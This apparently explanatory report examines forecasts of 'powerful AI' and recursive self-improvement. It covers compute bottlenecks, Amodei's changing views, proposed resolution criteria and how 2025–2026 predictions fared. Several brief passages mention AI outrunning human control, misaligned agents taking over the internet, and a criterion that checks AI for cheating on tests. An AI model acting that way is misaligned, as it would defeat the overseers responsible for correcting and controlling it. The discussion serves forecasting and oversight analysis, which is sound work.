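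Faster progress in 2026 also does not show that r is above 1. Handing research to AI speeds up progress even if r is 0.7, though at that value the speedup fades as problems get harder. METR's finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled fits either case, especially since companies were also adding chips. Better evidence that r is above 1 would be doubling times that kept getting shorter at a company whose computing power was not growing.

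### Scarce computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training or running models, which requires chips. If these are scarce, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, which measured how well one research input can replace another in Benjamin Jones's model, applies here too. In his model a laboratory could move money between inputs. With a fixed stock of chips it cannot, so the limit is tighter. If experiments account for a share s of research, unlimited thinking speeds up progress by at most

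(1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

With s at one half, the limit is twofold if σ is 0.5 and sixteenfold if σ is 0.8. Extra thinking achieves nothing if σ is zero, and the limit disappears once σ reaches 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one version of the analysis, σ is well above 1, so researchers could easily make up for scarce chips. In the other, which accounts for useful experiments growing along with the leading models, σ is close to zero. The first result permits an explosion and the second rules it out, but the data are too limited to show which is correct.

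In a summary on LessWrong, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Chips that could run a hundred experiments last year might run three hundred this year, so computing power would limit research less as software improved. This argument works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but not for questions about how the largest models behave if the largest model always takes up the whole cluster. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research depends on the largest models, and that share matters more to this dispute than any general estimate of σ.

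A shortage of chips is more likely to slow the loop than stop it. Companies keep buying chips, and AI good enough to do its own research could earn a lot of money to pay for them.

### How Amodei's view changed

In a footnote to his 2024 essay, Amodei writes that AI will probably help to build better AI and will "continue to get smarter quickly". He predicted that extra ability would eventually stop making much difference to science outside AI, because experiments, data and other factors would limit the pace of research, but he never predicted that ability itself would plateau.

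By January 2026 Amodei thought the loop was already running, because AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models. He said one generation might be able to build the next autonomously in "only 1–2 years", or between January 2027 and January 2028. He also imagined a world with billions of minds much smarter than people at everything, which goes well beyond what the 2024 definition requires.

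Around the same time, he told the journalist Ross Douthat that he doubted a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at some of these problems. He said the intelligence ceiling is extremely high in chess and Go, but in biology "you just have to interact with the world". He added that an AI that didn't need to consider people could perhaps go to Mars and build its own society, but that there is a maximum rate at which AI can improve human society humanely. So part of the limit he describes is a choice about how to use AI.

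In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He thought that this process, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully "if at all". He called for slower progress, hoping to gain a year or two for safety work before models reached critical levels of capability. In January he had called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on, and had allowed only for slight moderation.

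Amodei goes further in his November essay, where his proposed principles for legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", though he still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable.

He has clearly changed his view of how fast AI would improve and what to do about it, but apparently not his view of the limits on science. The two views are compatible, but together they imply that better minds matter far more in some fields than in others. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet. Breaking into computers is more like chess than medicine, because an attacker finds out within seconds whether a move has worked. On this view, an intelligence explosion would make AI more dangerous well before it shortened drug trials.

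### The charge of a frozen level

Within days of the 2024 essay's publication, critics noticed how little it says about AI that keeps improving. Mowshowitz, in *AI #86*, accepted the essay as an exercise in imagining benefits but not as a baseline. He said he would be very surprised if AI stayed in the range of "powerful AI" for five or more years while life otherwise remained normal. He also thought biology could advance faster than Amodei expected if AI were smart enough to find experiments that needed less time and less regulatory approval. He reported that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, read the essay as a lower bound on what AI could do if the worst risks were removed.

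In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, one participant complained that it assumes a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest people, without arguing that progress would stop there. Another pointed to the footnote, where Amodei says that AI will keep improving. That answers the complaint as stated. A more careful complaint, which the footnote does not answer, is that Amodei gives reasons why extra intelligence would meet limits, but none for thinking that they take effect at about the level of a Nobel laureate rather than far above it.

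The participants' main example was physical technology. If much smarter AI could design machines that build things atom by atom, or simply good humanoid robots, experiments would no longer have to wait for people to carry them out. One participant thought robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Robots would remove delays in setting up and running experiments, but cells would still take the same time to grow.

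In the same discussion, the participant who made the original complaint expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI beat top experts in 2027 and whoever was in control went as fast as possible. That is more than a million times the sunlight that reaches the earth, so most of the collectors would have to be in space, and production would have to double about every three months for eight years. Amodei's caution seems better founded than this forecast. A participant who works at Anthropic gave odds of 30% to 40% that technology on this scale would arrive within the essay's 5 to 10 years, and thought that otherwise the essay described a fairly good outcome.

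Amodei's explanation is partly about what is desirable. He expected some readers to find his predictions tame, and replied that this is good because the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb. Matthew Barnett, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that predictions should be about what is likely, not what would be good for society. The objection is fair, since the essay calls its claims predictions. The first participant had also asked Amodei to say so if he expected people to hold progress back deliberately. Amodei did not say so in 2024, but by September 2026 he was asking people to hold progress back.

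Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is not reassured by this. He takes Amodei to admit that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example on safety. In the passage he discusses, Amodei concedes only that a company in the lead also accelerates the field. Still, a company that tries to stay in the lead while AI improves itself has no obvious reason to stop at the level of a Nobel laureate unless a rule makes it stop.

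### What each outcome does to the forecast

If the systems' quality plateaued near human genius, the 2024 essay's 5 to 10 year forecast would change little. The number of copies would still grow and their costs would fall, so the forecast would depend on the limiting factors, above all laboratories and clinical trials.

If AI kept improving steadily, biology would benefit mainly because better researchers need fewer experiments. In the earlier example of a ten-year project, cutting the rounds of cell experiments from 30 to six made the project at most ten times faster. An AI that needed only three rounds could double that limit. Medicine would gain less, because smarter AI would do less to shorten clinical trials than to reduce laboratory work.

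An intelligence explosion would make the forecast too cautious about biology, provided that people kept control and allowed the results to be used. It would also make the forecast a poor test of Amodei's argument, because if far better systems cured most diseases in six years, nobody could tell whether a country of geniuses would have done the same. If even those systems failed to do so in ten years, that would be strong evidence against the argument. The forecast would not apply if people lost control of the systems, because it assumes AI that does what people want.

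Deliberate slowing would come closest to the world of the 2024 essay, in which AI stays near human genius for years while science catches up. A speed limit on self-improvement might keep AI at that level if the limit applied to every leading company and country. It might also delay powerful AI by the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. That delay would not count against his original forecast, but it would make his September 2026 deadline for curing most major diseases harder to meet.

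## Turning the definition into criteria a forecast can resolve

Anthropic forecast powerful AI for late 2026 or early 2027 but gave no resolution criteria, the written conditions for judging whether a forecast came true. To score the forecast, someone has to rewrite Amodei's definition so that two people judging the same evidence independently would reach the same verdict.

The first obstacle is the wording, because people can reasonably disagree about "smarter", "most" and "relevant", and Amodei's list of fields ends in "etc.". Suppose a system surpasses Nobel laureates in mathematics, programming and engineering but not in biology or writing. It passes in most of the fields he names, three of five. But if a critic splits biology into ten fields, such as immunology and neuroscience, the same system passes in only three of 14.

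The forecast is also loosely worded. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which would not be proved wrong if powerful AI failed to emerge by then. The company's public summary uses the word "expect", so its forecast can be proved wrong, but it is unclear whether "early 2027" ends in March, April or June.

Outsiders may also be unable to see the system. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would exist, not that anyone would release it, so a company could have a system that meets the definition months before the public has any evidence. The people who would know work for that company, and many own shares in it. They could be biased toward announcing the system, because the news might attract investors, or against announcing it, because the news might attract regulators.

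### Six conditions at once

A system must have all six properties, so the forecast is more demanding than it looks. Suppose each property has an 80% chance of being in place by the deadline. The chance of having all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, if they are independent, and 80% if they are always either all present or all missing. It could even be zero, because the six 20% chances of a property being missing add up to 120%, which is enough for at least one property to be missing in every possible outcome.

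The actual chance is probably towards the upper end, because better training tends to improve intellect, computer use and autonomy together. The number of copies depends more on chips, so it could lag behind. If the other five properties are either all met or all missed, and the number and speed of copies are independent of them, the chance of all six is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

Errors in judging multiply in the same way. If a judge recognises each property 95% of the time, a system that has all six will be judged to lack at least one about a quarter of the time. Forecasters should therefore give a probability for the whole list as well as for each property. Two people who both say 80% for every property may give very different probabilities that powerful AI will arrive.

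### Greenblatt's version

In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make Anthropic's prediction concrete. He defined powerful AI by the three kinds of work mentioned earlier and set a standard for each.

- **AI research.** AI could advance the field with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would with the same data and computing power.
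- **Other science.** In most relevant fields, AI could do virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory, once it had enough background.
- **Office work.** AI could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. There would be enough copies to take over a substantial share of such work in the United States, which he tentatively put at more than a quarter.

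Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could not do "any of these" by the start of July 2027. He chose that date because he charitably read "early 2027" as the first half of the year.

He treats AI research as the minimum. AI companies will try to automate it as soon as they can, and their employees could tell fairly easily whether they had succeeded. Other fields would take longer to judge, because AI would need specialised knowledge and organisations adopt new technology slowly. If a company kept its best system to itself, outsiders might wait even longer, though he expects strong public evidence soon afterwards.

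These proxies are an improvement because observers can check more easily whether AI has taken over a job than whether it is smarter than a laureate, but they still leave gaps. "Any of these" could mean that AI fails at all three kinds of work or at just one, so a system that automates AI research but not chemistry could be scored either way. The employees best placed to judge the first proxy have a stake in the answer. And AI could replace a company's researchers by equalling them, whereas Amodei requires it to surpass laureates.

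Greenblatt also considered a narrower reading, in which AI could do any single job but not run a whole research company, because its copies lacked the variety of a human staff. He rejected this reading because it does not fit the phrase "country of geniuses". A company defending its forecast might be tempted by the narrower reading, given how alike copies of one model are.

### How forecasting sites word their questions

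Metaculus, a site that collects probability estimates from the public, has had a question on "weakly general" AI since January 2020. More than 1,700 people had forecast on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) by late 2025. A single system must pass four tests:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell programs from people;
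- score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

These were sensible choices in 2020, when games were a standard test of AI, but they no longer work well. The Loebner Prize stopped running, so judges have to decide what would have won it. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, the earliest by GPT-3. That left only the video game, so the date of "weakly general AI" depended on whether anyone chose to have a modern system learn a forty-year-old game, which has little to do with how general AI is.

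Metaculus also has a stricter question. Its conditions, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, include general robotic abilities and a two-hour conversation in which judges try hard to identify the machine. Powerful AI could exist without meeting the robotics condition, because Amodei does not require skill with robots beyond controlling existing ones. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small play-money market, nevertheless put the chance that the question is too easy at 76%.

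The rules for judging matter as much as the tests. One version of the Metaculus wording, copied on Manifold, allows three ways to settle the question: a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts of his choice. The second lets the developers decide, though they have an interest in the outcome. The official date is when someone first describes the system in public, so one that a company finished in February 2027 and revealed in September would count as arriving in September.

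Relying on one judge is risky too. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, so the traders had to discuss which other market's rules to adopt. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet more because they considered such experts biased.

### One proof, several verdicts

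Questions about discoveries must also specify how much people may help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found the proof, which solves one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied a series of ideas that astonished him, including a crucial one about how long a chain of constructions the argument needed. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

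Whether AI solved the problem depends on the wording of the question.

| Question or prize | Condition | Verdict on the Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, a panel of AI experts | AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem | Yes |
| Metaculus, 2024 | An AI "operating independently" solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | No, on both counts |
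| Manifold | A peer-reviewed paper or official acceptance by Clay, with limits on human help | Not yet, and the human help may rule it out |
| Clay's prize | A correct proof that mathematicians broadly accept because they understand it | Not yet |

The first wording comes from LEAP (2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. The other wordings come from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026).

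Peer review was a reasonable way to establish a proof's correctness when these questions opened. Computers have now checked this proof, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) points out that it came without an explanatory paper, so a journal would have nothing readable to review. The Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledges that it wrote its rules when formal proof checking was far less developed, but it still wants human understanding as well as correctness. That requirement suits a mathematics prize, but it is a bad way to date an AI system's abilities because people could take years to understand a proof.

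Independence is easier to establish for another Millennium problem, on whether the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that in September 2026 a group of OpenAI agents produced a proof that the equations can break down. But even that proof led to a dispute over credit.

Prizes for people are no more reliable as criteria. Metaculus resolved *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* as yes, but forecasters on its *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) gave a median date of 2045. Manifold's *AI*, a market on a major scientific discovery by 2030, required only "Nobel Prize worth" work, and traders disagreed about whether AlphaFold counted.

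A bet between the mathematician Daniel Litt and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu had clearer terms. In March 2025 Litt gave three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt himself was to judge the quality, which was a weakness because a bet should not depend on the loser acting honourably. He did act honourably, conceding in August 2026, before any AI had produced such a paper, because he expected one very soon.

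Litt also learned that the test showed less than he had thought. He said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that he had imagined an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which was "definitely not true". The AI's best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do, so any criterion for powerful AI has to test breadth directly.

### A worked set of criteria

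The table applies these lessons to Amodei's October 2024 definition. The system must be finished by 30 June 2027, effectively Greenblatt's deadline, but judges get longer to collect the evidence. Other people could reasonably set the thresholds higher or lower.

| Property | Indicator and threshold | Source of evidence | Evidence due | Who judges | Met in letter but not in spirit if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
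| Intellect | Judges prefer its work to a laureate-level person's in at least 26 of 40 blind comparisons, in at least six of ten fields | Unpublished solutions and research proposals | 31 March 2028 | Winners of the top award in each field | It wins on polish, or only on questions that people chose |
| Interfaces | Beats the best of five leading specialists at 18 or more of 20 kinds of computer work | Recorded jobs for real employers | 31 December 2027 | Employers who do not know who did the work | The jobs use familiar software and unusually helpful suppliers |
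| Autonomy | Clients accept at least 24 of 30 projects that take skilled staff two to four weeks | Projects from outside the AI industry | 31 December 2027 | The clients, with an evaluator checking for cheating | The projects are strings of short tasks, or its questions make the client do the thinking |
| Physical tools | Matches an expert-led team in at least two of three laboratories that are new to it | Laboratory records | 31 December 2027 | Independent scientists | Each experiment has one easily measured number to improve |
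| Copies and speed | The training chips can run two million copies, each finishing jobs ten times as fast as a person | A trial on 1% of the chips | 31 July 2027 | An outside evaluator with access to the datacenter | A cheaper imitation of the model takes the test |
| Cooperation | A thousand copies beat one copy with the same computing budget, and equal an expert human team, on six of ten projects | Projects whose parts depend on one another | 31 December 2027 | The clients | The work divides so neatly that the copies never need to cooperate |

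One version of the system, with the same settings, must pass every row. Otherwise a company could use an expensive model to beat laureates and run two million copies of a cheaper one. People may answer the system's questions during a test but may not suggest an approach, and the organisers keep every message so that judges can check that nobody did.

The organisers choose the ten fields before testing begins, two from each of the five areas Amodei names. This settles what "most" and "relevant" mean, but it leaves out most of science. "Smarter" is defined as winning at least 26 of 40 comparisons in a field. If the system and the laureates were equally good, it would pass in a given field only about 4% of the time. If it had a 75% chance of winning each comparison, it would pass about 95% of the time.

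Covering ten fields requires 400 pieces of work from people at laureate level, which would be hard to get if they had to produce it specially. The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes a project that suggests an easier way. Eleven mathematicians challenged AI companies with problems they had recently solved but not published, so the AI could not have seen the answers and the human work for comparison already existed. Scientists in other fields could contribute unpublished results and unused research proposals in the same way.

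The threshold for autonomy is 80% because an employee whose clients rejected half of her projects would not keep her job for long. The row for copies may be the hardest to pass. If finishing work ten times faster requires thinking ten times faster, two million copies would need about ten times the output of the 50-trillion-token cluster in the earlier example. But Amodei wrote "millions", so a lower threshold would change his definition.

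Testing a system that exists only inside a company requires judges with access to it. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and he wants legislation to include them. They could run the tests and publish a verdict even if the company kept the details secret. If immediate publication would be dangerous, they could deposit a dated verdict with a third party and release it later. If a company refused access, the forecast should be marked "unresolved", because resolving it as "no" would reward forecasters for the company's secrecy.

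### Three ways to judge intellect

The first row relies on a blind panel, which is slow and expensive. Organisers could instead use a battery of tests, or measure how much the system speeds up a field of research.

A test battery is the cheapest option and gives results within days. The pass mark is public, and keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers. But Wolf's objection applies because the battery cannot show whether a system asks good questions of its own. It also becomes less useful as models improve, as the Metaculus tests did.

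A panel can judge whether a question is worth asking, but its members will have opinions about AI. In Grove's article, the chemistry laureates Stefan Hell and Walter Gilbert doubt that AI could do prizeworthy work without much human help, while Michael Levitt is astonished by its progress. Judges therefore should not know which work is the AI's. An editor would have to rewrite every piece in a common style and length, because a submission of 17 million lines of code, for example, would obviously be the AI's. The organisers should also ask the judges to guess which pieces came from AI, because the comparison is not blind if they usually guess correctly.

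Experts can also be wrong about originality. Several journals rejected Francisco Mojica's correct explanation of CRISPR, and a panel of laureates might have done the same. To test the panel, organisers could include little-known proposals from decades ago, some of which led to important discoveries. If the panel could not pick out the ones that did, it would be a poor judge of new proposals.

Amodei's estimates could support a measure based on effects. He puts the rate of major discoveries in biology at about one a year now, and ten times that with powerful AI. If discoveries arrive at random at an average of one a year, the chance of four or more in a given year is about 2%. At an average of ten a year, the chance of three or fewer is about 1%. A single year's count would therefore distinguish the two rates well, if anyone could recognise major discoveries that quickly. But defining powerful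 AI by its effect on biology would make Amodei's forecast that it will speed up biology true by definition, so a field such as mathematics or AI research would be a better choice.

"Speed-up" needs a careful definition too. When Greenblatt writes that AI makes research engineers twice as fast, he means that the company gains as much as if they all did their whole job, meetings included, at double speed. Their output might not double, because they may have to wait for computing power. He estimates that even a tenfold speed-up of engineers might make AI progress only about 70% faster. He also warns against using AI's share of the code as a measure of speed-up. In 2025 Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at only 20% to 40%, although AI was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

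### Two difficult cases

Suppose a system passes every benchmark but discovers nothing, which is roughly GPT-6 Astra's record in theoretical physics. This system would pass a test battery. A panel would probably fail it, as long as half the work was research proposals rather than solutions to set problems. A measure of effects would show some speed-up, because researchers would save time on calculations, but far less than a tenfold one.

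A system might make a great discovery with heavy human steering. The Riemann proof may be an example, depending on how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. A test battery would not count the discovery. A panel that saw only the finished proof would be impressed and would credit the system with its human partner's ideas. A measure of effects would not register one discovery as a change in the rate. If such partnerships became common and made discoveries ten times as often, the system would pass that measure, even though it could not work without people.

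| Design | Passes every benchmark but discovers nothing | Great discovery with heavy human steering |
|---|---|---|
| Test battery | Wrongly passes it | Ignores the discovery |
| Blind panel | Fails it, if the work includes research proposals | Wrongly passes it, unless the rules limit human help |
| Measured speed-up | Fails it, if the threshold is high | Misses one discovery, but wrongly passes it if there are many |

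The best way to find out how much the steering mattered is to repeat the work without the person. Anthropic could give the same model everything mathematicians had published before Alpöge began, withhold his suggestions and run it several times. If any attempt found a proof, his help was not essential, but if none did, the result would be less clear, because the model might have succeeded on the next attempt. The model must also have finished training before the proof came out, so Anthropic would have to keep the old version.

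The panel is the best of the three designs because rules and records can fix its main weakness. The other two can support it. A test battery can rule out, with little effort, systems that are not worth a panel's time, and a measured speed-up can later show whether the panel was right. This way, organisers could answer "no" to Anthropic's forecast within weeks of the June 2027 deadline, but a "yes" might take until March 2028.

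## Forecasts of when powerful AI arrives and how they have fared

Amodei and Anthropic have given several dates for powerful AI since October 2024. The best known and firmest is late 2026 or early 2027.

| When | Who | Forecast | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | Possibly "as early as 2026", possibly much later | 2026 at the earliest |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | By mid-2027 |
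| March 2025 | Amodei, in an interview | In two, three or "maybe four years" | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Possibly one to two years away | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Likely if current trends last "a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 |

In March 2025, Anthropic credited its expected date for powerful AI to Amodei's essay, but the essay, published five months earlier, gave that date only as the earliest he thought possible. As Redwood Research notes, Anthropic also told the White House that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". That claim is much safer because it allows until January 2029, when the administration ends.

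Amodei was less definite when he spoke for himself that month at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he was 70% or 80% confident that models as intelligent as Nobel laureates "across a whole bunch of fields" would arrive within two to four years. That confidence applies to arrival by March 2029, so he was less sure of early 2027.

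The expected date has since moved back. In March 2025 it was about 24 months away, or around March 2027. In June 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI likely if AI's scaling laws, by which models improve as computing power grows, held for another year or two. The middle of that range is December 2027, about nine months later than the earlier forecast. The early end, June 2027, is still just inside Anthropic's original window.

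Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly its original view. In May 2026 he predicted that AI would be able to design its own successors by December 2028. This prediction is compatible with the 2027 date, but its deadline is 18 months after Anthropic's window closes.

By early December 2026 Anthropic had not announced that any system met the definition. In November Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". But he also proposed laws to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which suggests he thinks it has not yet happened.

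### Greenblatt's doubts

In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic had given no probability for its own prediction, so he assumed it meant about 50%. If powerful AI does not arrive by then, Greenblatt's forecast will have given that outcome less than twice the probability that Anthropic's did (94% against 50%). If it does arrive, Anthropic's forecast will have given that outcome more than eight times the probability that Greenblatt's did (50% against 6%). Non-arrival would therefore be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's general view of AI, which is one reason to look at earlier predictions as well.

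His main argument was that Anthropic's date required progress far faster than the trend. At the time, METR's data pointed to a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% reliability by the end of 2026, and 3 hours at 80%. He guessed that horizons on an AI company's own engineering tasks were only about half as long as METR's.

He also expected delays after AI became good at engineering. METR compares AI with competent engineers, but AI would have to beat the best engineers at the hardest tasks to automate the work fully. In his view, AI often takes more than a year to go from competent performance to beating the best, and the last few missing skills may be the hardest to add. Even after AI could do all of a company's engineering, powerful AI might take another one to four years.

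Greenblatt considered several ways progress might beat the trend. One was a breakthrough, but he thought breakthroughs large enough to change the trend in automated software engineering came only about once a decade. Another was that AI would accelerate its own development, but he expected a large effect only once AI was more capable.

He had more sympathy for the simpler objection that AI had been able to work as a software engineering agent for only about 18 months, and had improved so fast that another 18 months might be enough to automate the job. The trends he relied on also covered only a short period. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers at AI companies more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

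### His milestones, checked

Anthropic had published no predictions for the months before powerful AI, so Greenblatt derived some from the AI 2027 scenario. In that scenario, AI took 27 months to get from roughly the level of October 2025 to powerful AI. Anthropic's predicted date left about 17 months, so he compressed the scenario's events into about 60% of the time.

The speed-ups in the table are in Greenblatt's sense, so they measure engineers' value to the company and not their output.

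| Date | What should have happened if Anthropic was right | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes day-long tasks; people write very little code | Roughly met, a month or two late |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks | Task length missed; speed-up disputed |
| September 2026 | Engineers 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months | Task length missed by a wide margin; speed-up unclear |
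| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge software projects that are easy to check | Largely met, months early |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering | No public evidence that it can |
| February 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists | Not yet due |

The results for task length follow Greenblatt's rule of halving METR's figures. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours becomes at least eight, or about a working day. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week becomes about 20 hours, a quarter of the two weeks forecast for June. If "many months" means at least three, or about 500 working hours, the September milestone was 25 times Astra's horizon. Closing that gap would take more than four and a half doublings, or about 17 months at the pace METR reported in November.

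AI became able to do large, easy-to-check projects earlier than forecast. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini's team of Claude agents wrote a compiler, which is close to Greenblatt's example of such a project, though Carlini had to organise their work. The title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* sums up Greenblatt's view by spring ("SWE" stands for software engineering). He had also raised his estimate of the chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

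Engineers' speed is harder to judge. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists Greenblatt's article *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. A fourfold gain would have exceeded the June milestone, but the "if" and "actually" in the title show that Greenblatt doubted the gain.

One reading of METR's October assessment of Anthropic, explained below, is that AI was already making progress 70% faster. By Greenblatt's estimate, engineers would have to work about ten times as fast to produce that speedup. If this reading is right, either engineers had passed the September milestone or AI was contributing to research in ways his estimate left out. METR's figure could also be too high.

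In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's measurable predictions with events and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 the estimate was about 75%. For powerful AI to arrive by Anthropic's date, progress from October 2025 onwards had to be at about 160% of the scenario's pace. Even if the scenario was a poor guide to details, progress to mid-2026 was probably much slower than Anthropic's date required.

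AI improved faster than Greenblatt expected but more slowly than Anthropic's date required. A time horizon of one working week is two and a half times the 16 hours he had extrapolated, although METR measured it on a new set of tasks. He had said in advance that if this happened, he would move his own dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its date later.

### Ninety per cent of the code

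Amodei made his best-known interim prediction in the same CFR interview. He said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" (June to September 2025) and might be writing "essentially all" of it in 12 months (March 2026). He did not say whose code he meant. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

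The dispute was partly about which code the 90% referred to, which the prediction had not specified. In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. A month later Greenblatt's understanding was that it had not, though he called the situation "somewhat complicated". Later figures support Greenblatt's view. In an episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin gives Anthropic's own figure as 80%. Unless Anthropic had changed how it counted, Claude is unlikely to have been writing 90% of the whole company's code nine months earlier.

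According to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026), Anthropic then reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. So the prediction came true at Anthropic about a year after Amodei's deadline. Anthropic is an unusually favourable place to test it, since its engineers build the tool and can use it as much as they like. If Amodei meant code in general, nobody has shown that the prediction has come true.

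The delay, from six months to 18, could mean that Amodei's forecasts run about a year late, which would put powerful AI in early 2028. It could also mean that things take three times as long as he expects, which would put it in 2031. One prediction is not enough to show which correction is better, or whether either applies to a much harder milestone.

The figure is also a poor guide to how close powerful AI is. According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, but METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress had only doubled. As Wiblin points out, when AI takes over coding, coding becomes a smaller part of staff's work, and AI may be much worse at the rest.

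### Forecasts by outsiders

Forecasters outside the AI companies moved their dates sharply in November 2026, mainly because of METR's assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. One way to get this figure is to treat 80% of a doubling as 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4.

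Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project had not expected this. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November below 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

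They also give a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Powerful AI probably falls between these two milestones, because it must do more than AI research but need not surpass experts at everything. But neither milestone requires millions of copies, so both could be reached before powerful AI arrives.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

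- Extrapolating AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has taken over gives late 2027.
- Extrapolating how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028.
- Running their full model, but keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate for November, gives a median of February 2027. The date gets later if the simulations must also match slower progress in May.

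Most of these results rely on information from a single company, so they are less independent than they look. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If the true value of METR's figure were near 1.3 instead of 2, the case for such a large change in the forecast would be much weaker.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some forecasters are now overreacting, after ignoring what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their progress.

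The table also includes an earlier forecast from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. OpenAI's date was partly a goal, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the date could be quite wrong.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
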